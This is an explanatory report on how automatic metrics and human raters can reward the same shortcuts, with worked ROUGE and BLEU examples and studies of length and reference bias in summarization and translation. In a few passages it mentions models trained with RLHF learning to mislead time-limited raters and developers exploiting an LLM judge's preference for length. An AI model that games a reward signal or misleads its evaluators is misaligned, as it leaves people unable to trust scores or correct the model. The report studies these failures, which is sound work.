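# When automatic metrics and human raters are fooled by the same shortcut

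## How outputs are scored, and what counts as a shared failure

Most tasks given to summarizers, translation systems, chatbots and coding models have many acceptable answers. Ten translators will produce ten different good versions of the same paragraph, so nobody can grade a translation against a single answer key. Developers instead rely on two signals of quality: automatic metrics, which are programs that give each output a number, and human raters. Metrics are faster and cheaper, scoring thousands of outputs in minutes, but researchers generally treat human raters as the better judges.

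A shortcut is any way of scoring well without doing the task well, such as writing more or sounding sure. Sometimes one shortcut raises scores from both automatic metrics and human raters, so both are wrong about the same outputs. Most developers conclude that a new system is better when it beats the old one on both scores, but this assumes that metrics and raters tend to be wrong about different outputs.

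Researchers rarely examine how automatic scores relate to human ratings. In *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation*, Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues (2024) reviewed 110 papers from two 2023 conferences. Of these, 98 used automatic metrics, 59 used human raters and 53 used both. Only a small minority discussed whether the two sets of results correlated.

### Automatic scores

The simplest metrics compare an output with a reference, a version that a human wrote for the same input. ROUGE, a common metric for summaries since 2004, counts shared words. Suppose the reference summary of a news story is "The ferry sank after hitting a rock", and a system writes "The ferry sank after a storm". Five words of the output (the, ferry, sank, after, a) also occur in the reference. The reference has seven words, so recall, the share of the reference that the output covers, is 5/7, or 0.71.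 The output has six words, so precision, the share of the output that also occurs in the reference, is 5/6, or 0.83. Papers usually report the harmonic mean of the two as ROUGE-1, here 0.77, and often multiply it by 100. ROUGE-2 is calculated the same way from pairs of neighbouring words (0.55 here). ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even with gaps (0.77 here).

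Suppose another system writes "The boat struck a rock and went down". This summary is true, unlike the storm version, but only "the", "a" and "rock" match the reference, so ROUGE-1 drops to 0.40. Such accidents partly cancel out over thousands of summaries, so an average can still be informative, but the calculation doesn't take meaning, grammar or truth into account.

BLEU, which IBM researchers devised in 2001 for machine translation, also counts matches with a reference, but it is based on precision, the share of the output's runs of one to four words that appear in the reference. A repeated word gets credit at most as many times as it appears in the reference. BLEU also lowers the score of outputs that are too short, since a system could otherwise reach perfect precision by producing only a few safe words.

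COMET is a learned metric, a model fitted to past human judgments, whereas BLEU is a fixed rule for matching strings of words (*Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, 2024). Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, started from a language model already trained on text in many languages. They used it to turn the source sentence, the system's translation and the reference into lists of numbers, and fed comparisons of those lists into a small network. In the version of COMET that outputs a score directly, they then adjusted the whole model until its output came as close as possible to human raters' scores. COMET can give credit for a good paraphrase, but it can also pick up the raters' bad habits. Some of the ratings in use are old. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025), which describes Google Translate's learned metric, lists among the metric's training data direct scores that mostly non-expert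 raters gave between 2015 and 2023.

Code is usually scored with unit tests, each of which runs the program on a fixed input and checks the result. Problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, come with 34 tests on average, and Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, counted a program as correct only if it passed every one. Because unit tests check behaviour, a program can pass even if it looks nothing like the reference solution. It can also pass with a bug that shows up only on inputs the tests don't cover.

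The RLHF in that title stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method behind most chatbots. Developers collect human judgments of outputs, often choices between two answers, and train a reward model to predict them. They then train the chatbot to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. A reward model is therefore similar to COMET, but its scores are used to train a system and not just to grade it afterwards, so training reinforces any shortcut that raises the score.

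An LLM judge is a large language model asked to grade an output or choose between two, with or without a reference. In *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research on such judges and found that they often track human ratings better than word-matching metrics do. The correlations were still low to moderate and varied a good deal. The wording of the prompt could change the score, and some judges favoured long or polished answers over accurate ones.

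### Human ratings

"Human evaluation" covers several different activities. In direct scoring, a rater sees one output, usually next to the source text, and gives it a number. The best-known version in translation is direct assessment, which uses a scale from 0 to 100. WMT, the annual machine translation conference whose contests supply most of the public ratings, used it for years. The text shown with the output varies. At WMT 2020, raters of English-to-German translations worked from the source text, while crowd workers rating Chinese-to-English translations compared the output with a human reference, as BLEU does.

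In pairwise preference, the rater sees two outputs for the same input and says which is better. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users type their own prompt, read answers from two models and vote. In *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018), three crowd workers compared each pair of summaries for 100 news articles. They saw the article and the reference summary on the same screen and could answer "equally good".

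Expert error marking requires much more from raters. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a professional translator reads the document, highlights each error in the translation, and assigns it a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) assigns 5 points to a major error, 1 to a minor error and 0.1 to a minor punctuation error, so a sentence with two major errors and one minor error scores 11. Lower scores are better. Error Span Annotation (ESA) is a lighter version in which the rater marks major and minor errors without categorizing them, then gives an overall score from 0 to 100.

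Marking errors probably takes about a minute per paragraph, though times vary widely. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) averaged annotators' median times per translated paragraph and got 49 seconds for MQM and 34 for ESA. They had no timings for direct assessment but called it much faster, based on anecdotal evidence. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) found that professional translators took 77.8 seconds per paragraph when they saw one translation at a time and 53.7 when they saw three side by side. Times were about twice as long in a smaller trial in the same paper, which used different annotators and systems.

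People who vote between two outputs spend no set amount of time comparing them, and a Chatbot Arena user can vote after a glance. Researchers who ask people whether an answer is correct sometimes set a time limit. Wen and colleagues, following earlier studies, allowed three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and ten minutes to judge a program. Few people could read the whole passage in three minutes.

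Even careful human ratings can disagree. When Kocmi's group repeated WMT's MQM evaluation on the same translations, their annotators marked 0.53 errors per segment, compared with 3.37 in WMT's evaluation. When annotators went over the same documents again two months later, only about 30% of the errors they marked overlapped with their earlier ones. Rankings can also depend on the protocol. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compared several protocols on the same eight systems and found rankings so inconsistent that it was difficult to say which system was best.

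### Meta-evaluation and its assumption

Researchers choose among metrics by meta-evaluation. They take outputs that human raters have already scored, score them with the metric, and compute how closely the two sets of scores agree. *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations* (2025) defines a metric's reliability as whether it correlates with human judgments. Researchers can compare scores for single outputs or average scores for whole systems, and agreement is harder to achieve on single outputs. *References Matter* (2025) found weak or no correlation between reference-based metrics and human ratings of individual summaries. Correlations were lower on a dataset of summaries by large language models than on one that predates those models, though the datasets also differ in other ways.

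Meta-evaluation treats human ratings as the truth. If raters like a fluent wrong answer, a metric that also scores it highly does better than one that marks it down. Meta-evaluation can therefore select for metrics that share the raters' weaknesses.

Freitag and colleagues showed that the choice of raters can change which systems and metrics look best. They had professional translators mark errors in translations from WMT 2020 and compared the results with WMT's own ratings. For Chinese to English, the two system rankings correlated negatively. WMT's crowd workers had ranked a human translation last of the nine entries they rated, whereas the professionals ranked both human translations in their study above every machine translation. Measured against the professionals' ratings, the ranking of the automatic metrics changed completely, and almost all of the metrics agreed with the professionals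 better than the crowd workers did. A metric that looked mediocre in 2020 may therefore have been marked down for correct judgments. The professionals' ratings are not ground truth either, since annotators agree little on errors, but the professionals had the source text and the whole document in front of them and had to mark each error.

Newer statistical methods still treat human scores as correct. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) combines a small set of human scores with a large set of metric scores. It measures how far the metric departs from the raters on the small set, then uses that gap to correct the metric's average on the large set. Gao, Sicilia and Shi prove that the result is unbiased, which improves on using the metric alone. But the method estimates the difference between two systems' human scores, so if the raters fall for a shortcut,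 the corrected estimate includes their mistake in full.

### Shared failures and one-signal failures

In their account of RLHF, Wen and colleagues distinguish three things: actual correctness, the approval of human raters with limited time, and the automatic stand-in for that approval that developers use in training. A shared failure occurs when the metric and the raters both reward the same shortcut, so that both scores go up while correctness does not. In a one-signal failure, only the metric or only the raters reward the shortcut, so comparing the two scores reveals it.

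*A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) provides a clear example of a one-signal failure. The researchers trained a model to summarize news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. One version learned to predict each next word of the reference summary. Another was then trained further with ROUGE-L as the reward, so that it produced whole summaries and learned to favour those with higher scores. A mixed version used both objectives. For 100 articles, five crowd workers rated each summary from 1 to 10 for readability and for relevance, meaning how well it captured the article's important parts.

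| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE reward only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model with the best ROUGE scores wrote by far the worst summaries. One of them, about a Formula 1 race, starts with two normal sentences and then breaks into fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race." That summary scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, while the readable summary from next-word prediction scored 41.58. The fragments probably help because they contain words likely to appear in the reference, and ROUGE doesn't measure whether sentences are complete. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) used the same human ratings and found that a language model's estimate of a text's probability tracked readability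 better than ROUGE did.

Paulus's group recommended the mixed version and warned against optimizing ROUGE alone, and the 2018 summarization paper left the ROUGE-only model out of its comparison because the model's output was hard to read. The mixed version's result is more instructive. It beat next-word prediction on both ROUGE and human ratings, which is the pattern developers hope for, and it may well have been better. But the table cannot rule out that something other than quality raised both scores. Ruling that out would take evidence about correctness that neither signal used, such as hidden tests, experts without a time limit, or questions with known answers.

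To call something a shared failure, then, takes more than a suspicion that raters and metrics have similar tastes. Five questions need answers:

1. What was the shortcut?
2. What shows that the metric rewarded it?
3. What shows that raters rewarded it too?
4. Which outside check exposed it?
5. What other explanation remains?

The ROUGE-only model passes the first two questions but fails the third, because the raters marked it down. The fifth question is easy to skip and often the hardest to settle. If raters prefer long answers, for instance, they may be fooled by length, or the long answers may contain more of what they wanted, in which case nothing failed. This report applies the same five questions to seven candidate cases from summarization, translation, question answering and code. Some cases pass all five, while others pass only some, usually because nobody ran the outside check or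 because a second explanation fits the numbers about as well.

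## Summarization: longer summaries please both ROUGE and readers

A summarizer can often raise its ROUGE score by writing more, and readers also tend to rate longer summaries higher. Length is therefore an obvious candidate for a shortcut that inflates both scores. But it is hard to show that the higher scores are mistaken, because a longer summary usually tells the reader more.

### How extra words raise ROUGE

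Suppose a system writes three summaries of increasing length, and the reference is again "The ferry sank after hitting a rock". The usual ROUGE-1 score is F1, which combines recall and precision.

| Summary | Words | Matches | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ferry sank | 3 | 3 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| The ferry sank after a storm | 6 | 5 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| The ferry sank after a storm on Sunday near the old harbour | 12 | 5 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.53 |

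Adding the false phrase "after a storm" raises F1 from 0.60 to 0.77. Adding the day and the place lowers F1, even if both are true, because the reference doesn't mention them. Adding words to a summary never lowers recall, but it usually lowers precision.

F1 equals 2m/(c + r), where m is the number of matching words, c the length of the summary and r the length of the reference. Adding text therefore raises F1 whenever the share of added words that match is more than half the current F1. News summarizers in the late 2010s scored around 0.40, so F1 stayed about the same if one added word in five matched. Words like "the" and "of" can supply many of those matches until the summary contains each as often as the reference does.

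Before about 2015, researchers mostly avoided the problem by making every system write to the same length. Neural summarizers determined their own output length, and the field switched from reporting recall to reporting F1, which was expected to penalize long summaries. Sun, Shapira and colleagues (2019) tested that expectation in *How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length?* They had several systems summarize CNN/Daily Mail articles at many different lengths. The systems copied the article's opening sentences, picked sentences at random, picked the sentences most similar to the rest of the article, or used a neural model. F1 rose steeply with length and then declined slowly, and no system gained by going beyond 100 words. But the 16 systems they then compared averaged between 43 and 85 words, a range in which longer summaries still scored higher. Headlines have the same problem on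 a smaller scale. *Discrete Optimization for Unsupervised Sentence Summarization with Word-Level Extraction* (2020) used the first few words of a text as its headline and found that F1 peaked at about 18 words, 4.2 points above the usual 8-word baseline.

Length alone can raise a system's F1. The random system's F1 rose from 0.245 at 43 words to 0.296 at 85 words. Sun and colleagues therefore proposed dividing each system's F1 by the F1 of a random system with the same average length. A normalized score of 1.35 means the system scored 35% higher than random selection at the same length.

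| System | Average words | ROUGE-1 F1 | Random system's F1 | Normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up | 55 | 0.412 | 0.272 | 1.52 |
| Latent extractive | 82 | 0.409 | 0.296 | 1.38 |
| First three sentences | 85 | 0.401 | 0.296 | 1.35 |
| Pointer-generator with coverage | 62 | 0.392 | 0.280 | 1.40 |
| Latent extractive, compressed | 43 | 0.362 | 0.245 | 1.47 |

Copying the first three sentences beats the pointer-generator, a well-known neural model, on plain F1 but loses to it after normalization. Compressing the latent extractive system's summaries appears to make them much worse when they are scored on plain F1, but the compressed version has the third-best normalized score of the 16. The correction may go too far, though, since it is easier for short summaries to beat random selection by a wide margin, as the paper acknowledges.

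### Longer summaries of the wrong article

Even randomly chosen sentences come from the right article, so a longer random selection covers more of the story. Guo and Vosoughi (2023), in *Length Does Matter*, removed this advantage by shuffling summaries among articles, so that each was scored against the reference for a different article.

They tested 14 metrics on the output of three models, using news stories, how-to articles and Reddit posts. They held article and reference length roughly constant and estimated how much a score changed when a summary moved up ten percentiles in length. For news, ROUGE-1 rose by 0.72 points with the correct pairings and by 0.46 with shuffled ones. The figures were 1.43 and 0.86 for how-to articles, and 0.32 and 0.30 for Reddit posts. So at least 60% of the effect of length on ROUGE-1 remained when shuffling had made the summaries useless.

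Other metrics gave different results. ROUGE-2 gained 0.39 points per step on news but only 0.03 after shuffling, probably because pairs of neighbouring words rarely match by chance. BERTScore, which compares words by their learned numerical representations instead of their spelling, fell with length on all three shuffled datasets.

Some metrics that use no reference are also biased towards longer summaries. *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators* (2023) found that BARTScore and GPTScore, which score a summary by the probability a language model assigns to it, tended to give longer summaries higher scores. The exceptions were versions trained on XSum, a dataset of one-sentence summaries, which gave shorter ones higher scores. A metric's length bias may therefore come partly from the summaries it was trained on.

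### How readers rate longer summaries

Sun and colleagues also ran a pilot study in which crowd workers rated six systems' summaries of 60 news articles, answering six questions on a scale from 1 to 7. Across the systems, average informativeness correlated with average length at 0.96. In a second test, workers rated the opening sentences of articles, cut off at a maximum of 50, 70, 90 or 110 words. Informativeness rose with each increase in the limit, from 4.13 to 5.22. Verbosity ratings, where higher means less wordy, were 4.58, 4.35, 4.42 and 4.32.

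The paper's abstract reports that people preferred short summaries for verbosity but considered longer ones better overall. The data support both claims only weakly. The shortest summaries got the best verbosity score, but the paper's discussion reports no clear pattern, and none of the six questions covered overall quality. The workers were right about informativeness, since the 110-word version contains everything in the 50-word version and can hardly be less informative.

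A better test came from *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2022), the study behind the RoSE benchmark. Crowd workers rated the same summaries of 100 news articles by 12 systems under four protocols, with three ratings per summary. In the "prior" protocol, workers scored the summaries without seeing the article. In "reference-free", they judged whether the summary covered the article's important information. In "reference-based", they compared the summary with the reference. In the fourth, each reference was broken into small facts, and workers checked which of them appeared in the summary. The researchers then reduced the score of any summary longer than its reference.

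| Protocol | Correlation with summary length | Rank correlation with ROUGE-1 F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prior (no article) | 0.83 | -0.06 |
| Reference-free | 0.88 | -0.21 |
| Reference-based | -0.55 | 0.84 |
| Fact checking with length penalty | -0.30 | 0.64 |

Giving workers the article made surprisingly little difference. System scores with and without it had a correlation of 0.93. For the four workers who had rated enough summaries to check, their own ratings without the article predicted their ratings with it (0.40) better than other workers' ratings with the article did (0.19). We would expect this if workers relied on a general impression. That impression could still be right, since someone who hasn't read an article can guess that the longer summary covers more of it.

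The last column does not fit well with the idea of a shared failure, because ROUGE F1 did not agree with the raters who liked length. The system GSum wrote 40% more than GLOBAL, but their ROUGE-1 scores were nearly identical (45.5 and 45.2). All 12 systems already averaged more words than the references, so lower precision probably offset any recall they gained by writing more. Several metrics that favor recall did agree with the reference-free raters. For example, chrF, which counts matching runs of characters, had a rank correlation of 0.42 with them. Whether extra length raises both the metric's score and the raters' scores therefore depends on the metric and on how long the summaries already are.

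Something besides length also affected the ratings. GPT-3 and an older model, BART, wrote summaries of the same average length, 69.5 words. Raters who didn't see the reference summaries gave GPT-3 3.76 out of 5 and BART 3.52, although GPT-3's summaries contained 27% of the reference facts and BART's contained 37%. GPT-3 may have chosen different facts that were just as important, or raters may have responded to its style, as they can to confident writing.

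### Do longer summaries simply cover more?

The best evidence for this innocent explanation comes from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), in which Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. The raters' instructions listed six qualities of a good summary, giving more weight to those near the top. Capturing the essence of the post came first and being concise came fifth, so a rater who picked the fuller summary was often just following the instructions.

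Raters also scored summaries separately for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The models trained on human feedback beat those trained only to imitate reference summaries on all four, with the largest gap in coverage. If the extra length had been only padding, accuracy and coherence would probably not have improved.

The researchers found something similar in news. Raters gave the first three sentences of an article 6.23 out of 7 on average and the reference summary 5.54, but the opening sentences were about 50% longer. A regression predicted that cutting them to the length of the references would lower their score to 5.68, so about four-fifths of the gap was associated with length. The researchers then examined 143 of the comparisons, including 20 in which raters had preferred the opening sentences by three points or more. In 13 of those 20, the reference left out a key point,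 and in 10 it included information that wasn't in the article. The researchers agreed with the raters. But these cases had the largest margins, so they don't show whether raters were also right when the margin was small.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests the opposite. Raters edited summaries to improve them, and different people then chose between the original and edited versions.

| Effect of the edit on length | People preferred the edit | Reward model preferred the edit |
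|---|---|---|
| Longer | 88.6% | 89.2% |
| Shorter | 76.2% | 66.0% |

Both the people and the reward model were more likely to reject an edit meant to improve a summary if it made the summary shorter. The editor's intention is a rough independent check on which version was better, so this is the closest the evidence on length comes to showing a shared failure. It is not conclusive, because the edits that shortened summaries may have been less successful, but it suggests that a reward model can learn a bias toward length from raters and exaggerate it.

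Raters' preference for longer summaries seems fairly mild when the summaries come from one model. For pairs written by the larger imitation-trained model, always picking the longer summary would have matched a rater's choice 56.9% of the time, while two raters agreed 70.8% of the time. ROUGE also matched a rater's choice 56.9% of the time, so it predicted people's choices no better than a word count.

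### Comparing summaries at equal length

Stiennon and colleagues used a logistic regression to estimate what raters would prefer if two systems wrote equally long summaries. In symbols, the probability that a rater prefers system A's summary to system B's is

P(A preferred) = σ(θ_A − θ_B + β · log(L_A / L_B))

Here θ_A and θ_B are how much raters like each system apart from length, L_A and L_B are the lengths of the two summaries, and β is how strongly length affects the raters' preference. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. The researchers fitted the model to their human comparisons and then set the two lengths equal. The ratio of the lengths is then 1, and its logarithm is 0, so the length term disappears and only θ_A − θ_B remains.

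Adjusting for length lowered raters' preference for the largest feedback-trained model over the human-written references by about five percentage points, to about 65%. Roughly three-quarters of the model's lead over 50% remained. Length explained more of the gap, about a third, between this model and an imitation-trained model of the same size. The researchers had restricted the dataset to posts whose references were 24 to 48 tokens long, so length could affect ratings less than it can in most chatbot answers.

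Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) applied a similar correction to an LLM judge of chatbots in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Their regression also accounts for the difficulty of each instruction and assumes that each additional stretch of text counts for less. To test how easily a model could exploit length, they told the baseline model to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. Its win rates against its normal answers were 22.9% and 64.3%, respectively, before the correction and 41.9% and 51.6% after it.

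The correction also raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, the public voting site, from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena voters may like long answers too, so this supports the correction less than it appears to. Dubois and colleagues note that AlpacaEval's designers had left length uncontrolled because people showed similar biases in their data. Model developers later exploited the judge's preference for length to a degree that probably wouldn't have worked on people.

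Any such correction will remove too much if the extra words carry real content. Suppose system A usually conveys six important facts in 60 words and system B conveys four in 40. Readers prefer A because they want the other two facts, but the regression can attribute A's advantage to length. At equal length, the two systems may then look equally good. That result is fair if the summary has to fit on a phone screen but misleading for a doctor who needs all six facts. Guo and Vosoughi make a similar point about legal and medical summaries. Their method for correcting metric scores lets users set how much of the estimated length effect to remove. On a set of 100 articles, the corrected metrics agreed best with human ratings of coherence when the method removed only a quarter of that effect.

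The regression also needs every model to produce some long and some short answers, as *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out. If a model writes only long answers, its adjusted score is a guess about short answers it never wrote. A simpler approach is to fix the length in advance. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026), a study of LLM judges, kept only human summaries of 95 to 105 words and asked models to write 100 words. But the comparison then no longer tests whether a system can choose a suitable length.

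### Length preference in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies suggest that LLM judges favour length more than people do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) altered answers to add features such as length, vagueness or jargon, then compared the preferences of people, reward models and LLM judges. The judges differed most from people on length and vagueness. *AudioJudge* (2025) tested audio models as judges on pairs of spoken answers that people had rated as ties, where one answer was at least five tokens longer. Every model leaned towards the longer answer. Comparing judges with people can reveal any excess preference for length, but not the part of the preference that people share.

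The effect can be large. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of LLM judges in medicine, doubling an answer's length was associated with ranking 1.31 places higher on one set of questions and 1.66 to 3.00 places higher in multi-turn conversations. These comparisons held the question and the judge constant, but not the amount of useful information, so some longer answers may have deserved their rank.

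*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) used a measure that deals with this objection better. For pairs in which the better answer is already known, it takes the judge's accuracy when the longer answer is better and subtracts its accuracy when the shorter one is. A judge that ignores length should score near zero, even if longer answers are usually better. The study also examined informativeness separately, using questions about images. When the more informative answer was the wrong choice in 32% of pairs, judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers raised that share to half, accuracy fell to slightly above guessing. A judge that simply rewards detail can therefore look accurate if the more detailed answer is usually the correct one.

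Not every automatic judge favours length. *REPA* (2025) tested judges on Russian text and found that one model picked the longer answer in up to 57% of cases for one type of error, while two others stayed below 40%. *Penalizing Length* (2025) found the opposite bias in translation, where reference-free metrics underrate translations more as they get longer. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) leaves open whether the right amount of length preference is zero, since people often want detailed answers and sometimes ask for them.

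### Unsupported detail in XSum

Sometimes the extra detail in a summary is wrong, and human annotators can detect this much better than ROUGE. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) studied XSum, which pairs BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. For 500 articles, they showed three trained annotators the article with each summary, which came from either one of four systems or the BBC. They told the annotators to mark words that the article didn't support and to ignore the summary's general quality.

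They found unsupported content in 73% to 79% of the systems' summaries. In a second round, annotators could use Wikipedia and Google to check whether the unsupported content was true anyway. More than 90% of the best system's unsupported content was false. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. A system's summary said that "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had been elected mayor, and it still scored 45.7 on ROUGE-1.

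Across all the summaries, ROUGE-1 had a correlation of only 0.20 with the annotators' judgments of faithfulness, compared with 0.43 for a model trained to predict whether one text follows from another. The system with the highest ROUGE scores also had the most faithful summaries, but ROUGE was a poor guide to individual sentences. One reason is that 77% of the BBC's own summaries contained something that wasn't in the article. A system could raise its ROUGE score by guessing the same background details as the journalist, whether or not it had any basis for them.

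Only ROUGE failed here, because the annotators caught what it missed. Having the article was probably not enough by itself, because the reference-free raters in the study by Liu and colleagues had it too and scored systems much as they did without it. Those raters gave each summary a single score for how well it covered the article, whereas the XSum annotators had to check one sentence for claims that the article didn't support.

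## Translation: outputs that resemble the reference

A good translation means the same as the source text, but many evaluations leave the source out. BLEU compares a translation only with a reference, and raters who can't read the source language have to do the same. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) still describes this as the conventional method for crowd workers, whom WMT often used for translations into English. It is convenient because raters need only one language. But because the metric and the raters rely on the same reference, a misleading reference can mislead both.

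### A wrong name in the reference

Thompson and Post (2020), in *Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation in Many Languages via Zero-Shot Paraphrasing*, use the reference "Jason went to school at the University of Madrid." If a system writes "Berlin" instead of "Madrid", 9 of the output's 10 words match the reference (counting the full stop as a word), as do 7 of 9 word pairs, 6 of 8 three-word runs and 5 of 7 four-word runs. Its BLEU score is the geometric mean of those four fractions, 78.3 out of 100. "Jason attended the University of Madrid" is correct but scores only 41.1.

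Now suppose the mistake is in the reference. The source text has "Madrid", but the human translator wrote "Berlin". The same words don't match, so a correct translation scores 78.3, while one that repeats the translator's mistake scores 100.

A rater who sees only the reference and the output will probably make the same error as the metric. Such raters usually judge how much of the reference's meaning the output expresses, so the correct translation seems to name the wrong city. Anyone who could read the source would notice the problem in seconds. Systems probably don't often repeat a translator's mistake exactly, unless both misread the same ambiguous word or the system was trained on the reference. More often, a correct translation loses points with both the metric and the rater.

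A metric that is better at comparing meanings doesn't solve this. Thompson and Post's metric uses a translation model to estimate how likely the output is as a paraphrase of the reference. Unlike BLEU, it scores the correct paraphrase above the "Berlin" version. But they assume that the best possible output matches the reference perfectly. If the reference said "Berlin", the metric would presumably penalize "Madrid" just as heavily.

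### Do raters follow the reference's wording?

Even a correct reference could distort ratings if raters favour outputs that share its wording. Fomicheva and Specia (2016), in *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, tested this on Chinese news that four teams of professionals had each translated into English. They picked 100 machine translations whose similarity varied most from one reference to another. Twenty native English speakers, all professional translators or researchers in related fields, rated every output from 1 to 5 for how much of the reference's meaning it expressed, with five raters assigned to each reference. Another five, who could read Chinese, rated the outputs against the source.

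| Reference shown | Average human score (1–5) | BLEU (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.98 | 0.165 |
| 2 | 2.34 | 0.137 |
| 3 | 2.56 | 0.168 |
| 4 | 2.74 | 0.106 |

Raters scored the same 100 outputs much higher when shown reference 4 than when shown reference 1. They also agreed slightly more when they had the same reference. Their average kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.197 with the same reference and 0.163 with different ones. Fomicheva and Specia concluded that the reference strongly biases raters.

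Raters gave the output "But all this is beyond the control of you" an average of 3.4 when the reference was "But all this is beyond your control" and 2.0 when it was "However, not everything is up to you to decide." The paper treats these references as two ways of conveying the same message, but they don't mean quite the same thing, because the second leaves some things up to you. Raters who gave the output a lower score against the second reference may have been right.

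The BLEU scores also don't fit well with the idea that raters were counting shared words, since Reference 4 produced the lowest BLEU score and the highest human score. With four references and five raters for each, though, this could easily be chance.

Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017), in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation*, reanalysed the data and found mistakes in the confidence intervals. The original code used only 50 resamples, drew them without replacement, made each one too small, and set the interval limits too close together. After they fixed these problems, the intervals for same-reference and different-reference agreement overlapped. The average scores were also weak evidence of reference bias, because the averages for the four references spanned 0.76 points, while the averages of five people who shared a reference could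 span as much as 0.97.

Overlapping intervals don't show that raters ignore wording, so Ma and colleagues ran a new experiment. Professional translators corrected each machine translation using the source text, without seeing the reference. A corrected version should differ from the output only where the output was wrong, which makes it a fairer standard than an independent translation. Crowd workers then scored the outputs separately against the ordinary reference and the corrected version. If the workers favoured outputs that resembled the text they were compared with, some poor translations would have scored well against the reference and badly against the correction.

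That rarely happened. The two sets of human scores correlated at 0.885 on the same 100 Chinese-to-English outputs and at 0.854 on 70 English-to-Spanish ones. BLEU scores based on the ordinary references correlated with the human scores based on corrections at only 0.399 and 0.588.

The two studies differed in several ways:

- **Number of ratings.** The 2016 study had five raters for each reference and compared individuals, who agreed poorly throughout. The 2017 study averaged at least 15 ratings for each translation, after removing inconsistent workers and adjusting for how harshly each person scored.
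- **Measure of bias.** The 2016 study inferred bias from disagreement between raters. The 2017 study looked for translations that scored unfairly high or low compared with a correction.
- **Variety of references.** The 2016 study showed the same output beside four references. The 2017 study used just one ordinary reference for each output.

Averaging ratings cancels individual quirks but not a bias that all the raters share, and the 2017 study still found little sign of a shared bias. That study is the better evidence on wording. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) cites it as further support for reference bias, but it found the opposite.

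However, two translations in the 2017 study got unfairly low scores. For one, the reference contained a mistake. For the other, the source was "A straightforward man". The system wrote "Un hombre sencillo", a simple or unassuming man, and the reference was "Un hombre sincero", a sincere man. Both are accurate translations, but they mean different things in Spanish, and the raters didn't have the English source, which would have explained the difference.

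Ma and colleagues reasonably say that single cases like these are too few to show a general bias. But the cases are what we would expect from the "Madrid" example. On average, raters seem able to look past a reference's wording, but they can't look past its meaning when that meaning is wrong or is only one of several that the source allows.

### References written in translationese

Human translators often stay close to the word order and phrasing of the source, a style linguists call translationese. *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (Freitag, Grangier and Caswell, 2020) examined whether references in this style give an advantage to systems that also translate literally. Linguists paraphrased the German references from WMT 2019's English-to-German test as much as possible without changing the meaning. An earlier trial with milder instructions had produced only small edits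 and hardly affected the scores.

They then compared three systems. The first learned only from existing pairs of English and German sentences. The second added automatic post-editing, in which another model rewrites the output to sound more natural. The third added back-translation, or training on German text paired with machine translations into English. Raters scored the outputs against the English source on a scale from 0 to 100.

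| System | Human score | BLEU, usual reference | BLEU, paraphrased reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs only | 84.5 | 39.4 | 12.5 |
| With automatic post-editing | 86.1 | 34.6 | 12.7 |
| With back-translation | 87.8 | 37.9 | 12.9 |

With the usual reference, BLEU ranked the system the raters liked least first. With the paraphrased reference, it ranked the three systems in the same order as the raters. The gaps of 0.2 points are tiny, so this comparison would be weak evidence by itself. But paraphrasing also raised BLEU's rank correlation with human scores from 0.72 to 0.79 across all 22 systems entered at WMT 2019, and from 0.75 to 0.91 across the 2018 entries. The 2019 correlation for TER, which counts the edits needed to turn the output into the reference, stayed at 0.71.

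The matching phrases suggest why paraphrasing the references works. In the output of the system that raters ranked first in 2019, the four-token sequence that matched the usual references most often, 28 times, was the German for "he said" with its punctuation. Any system that keeps the order of the English sentence will get such matches. Matches with the paraphrased references, such as "Wheeling, West Virginia", were rarer and more informative.

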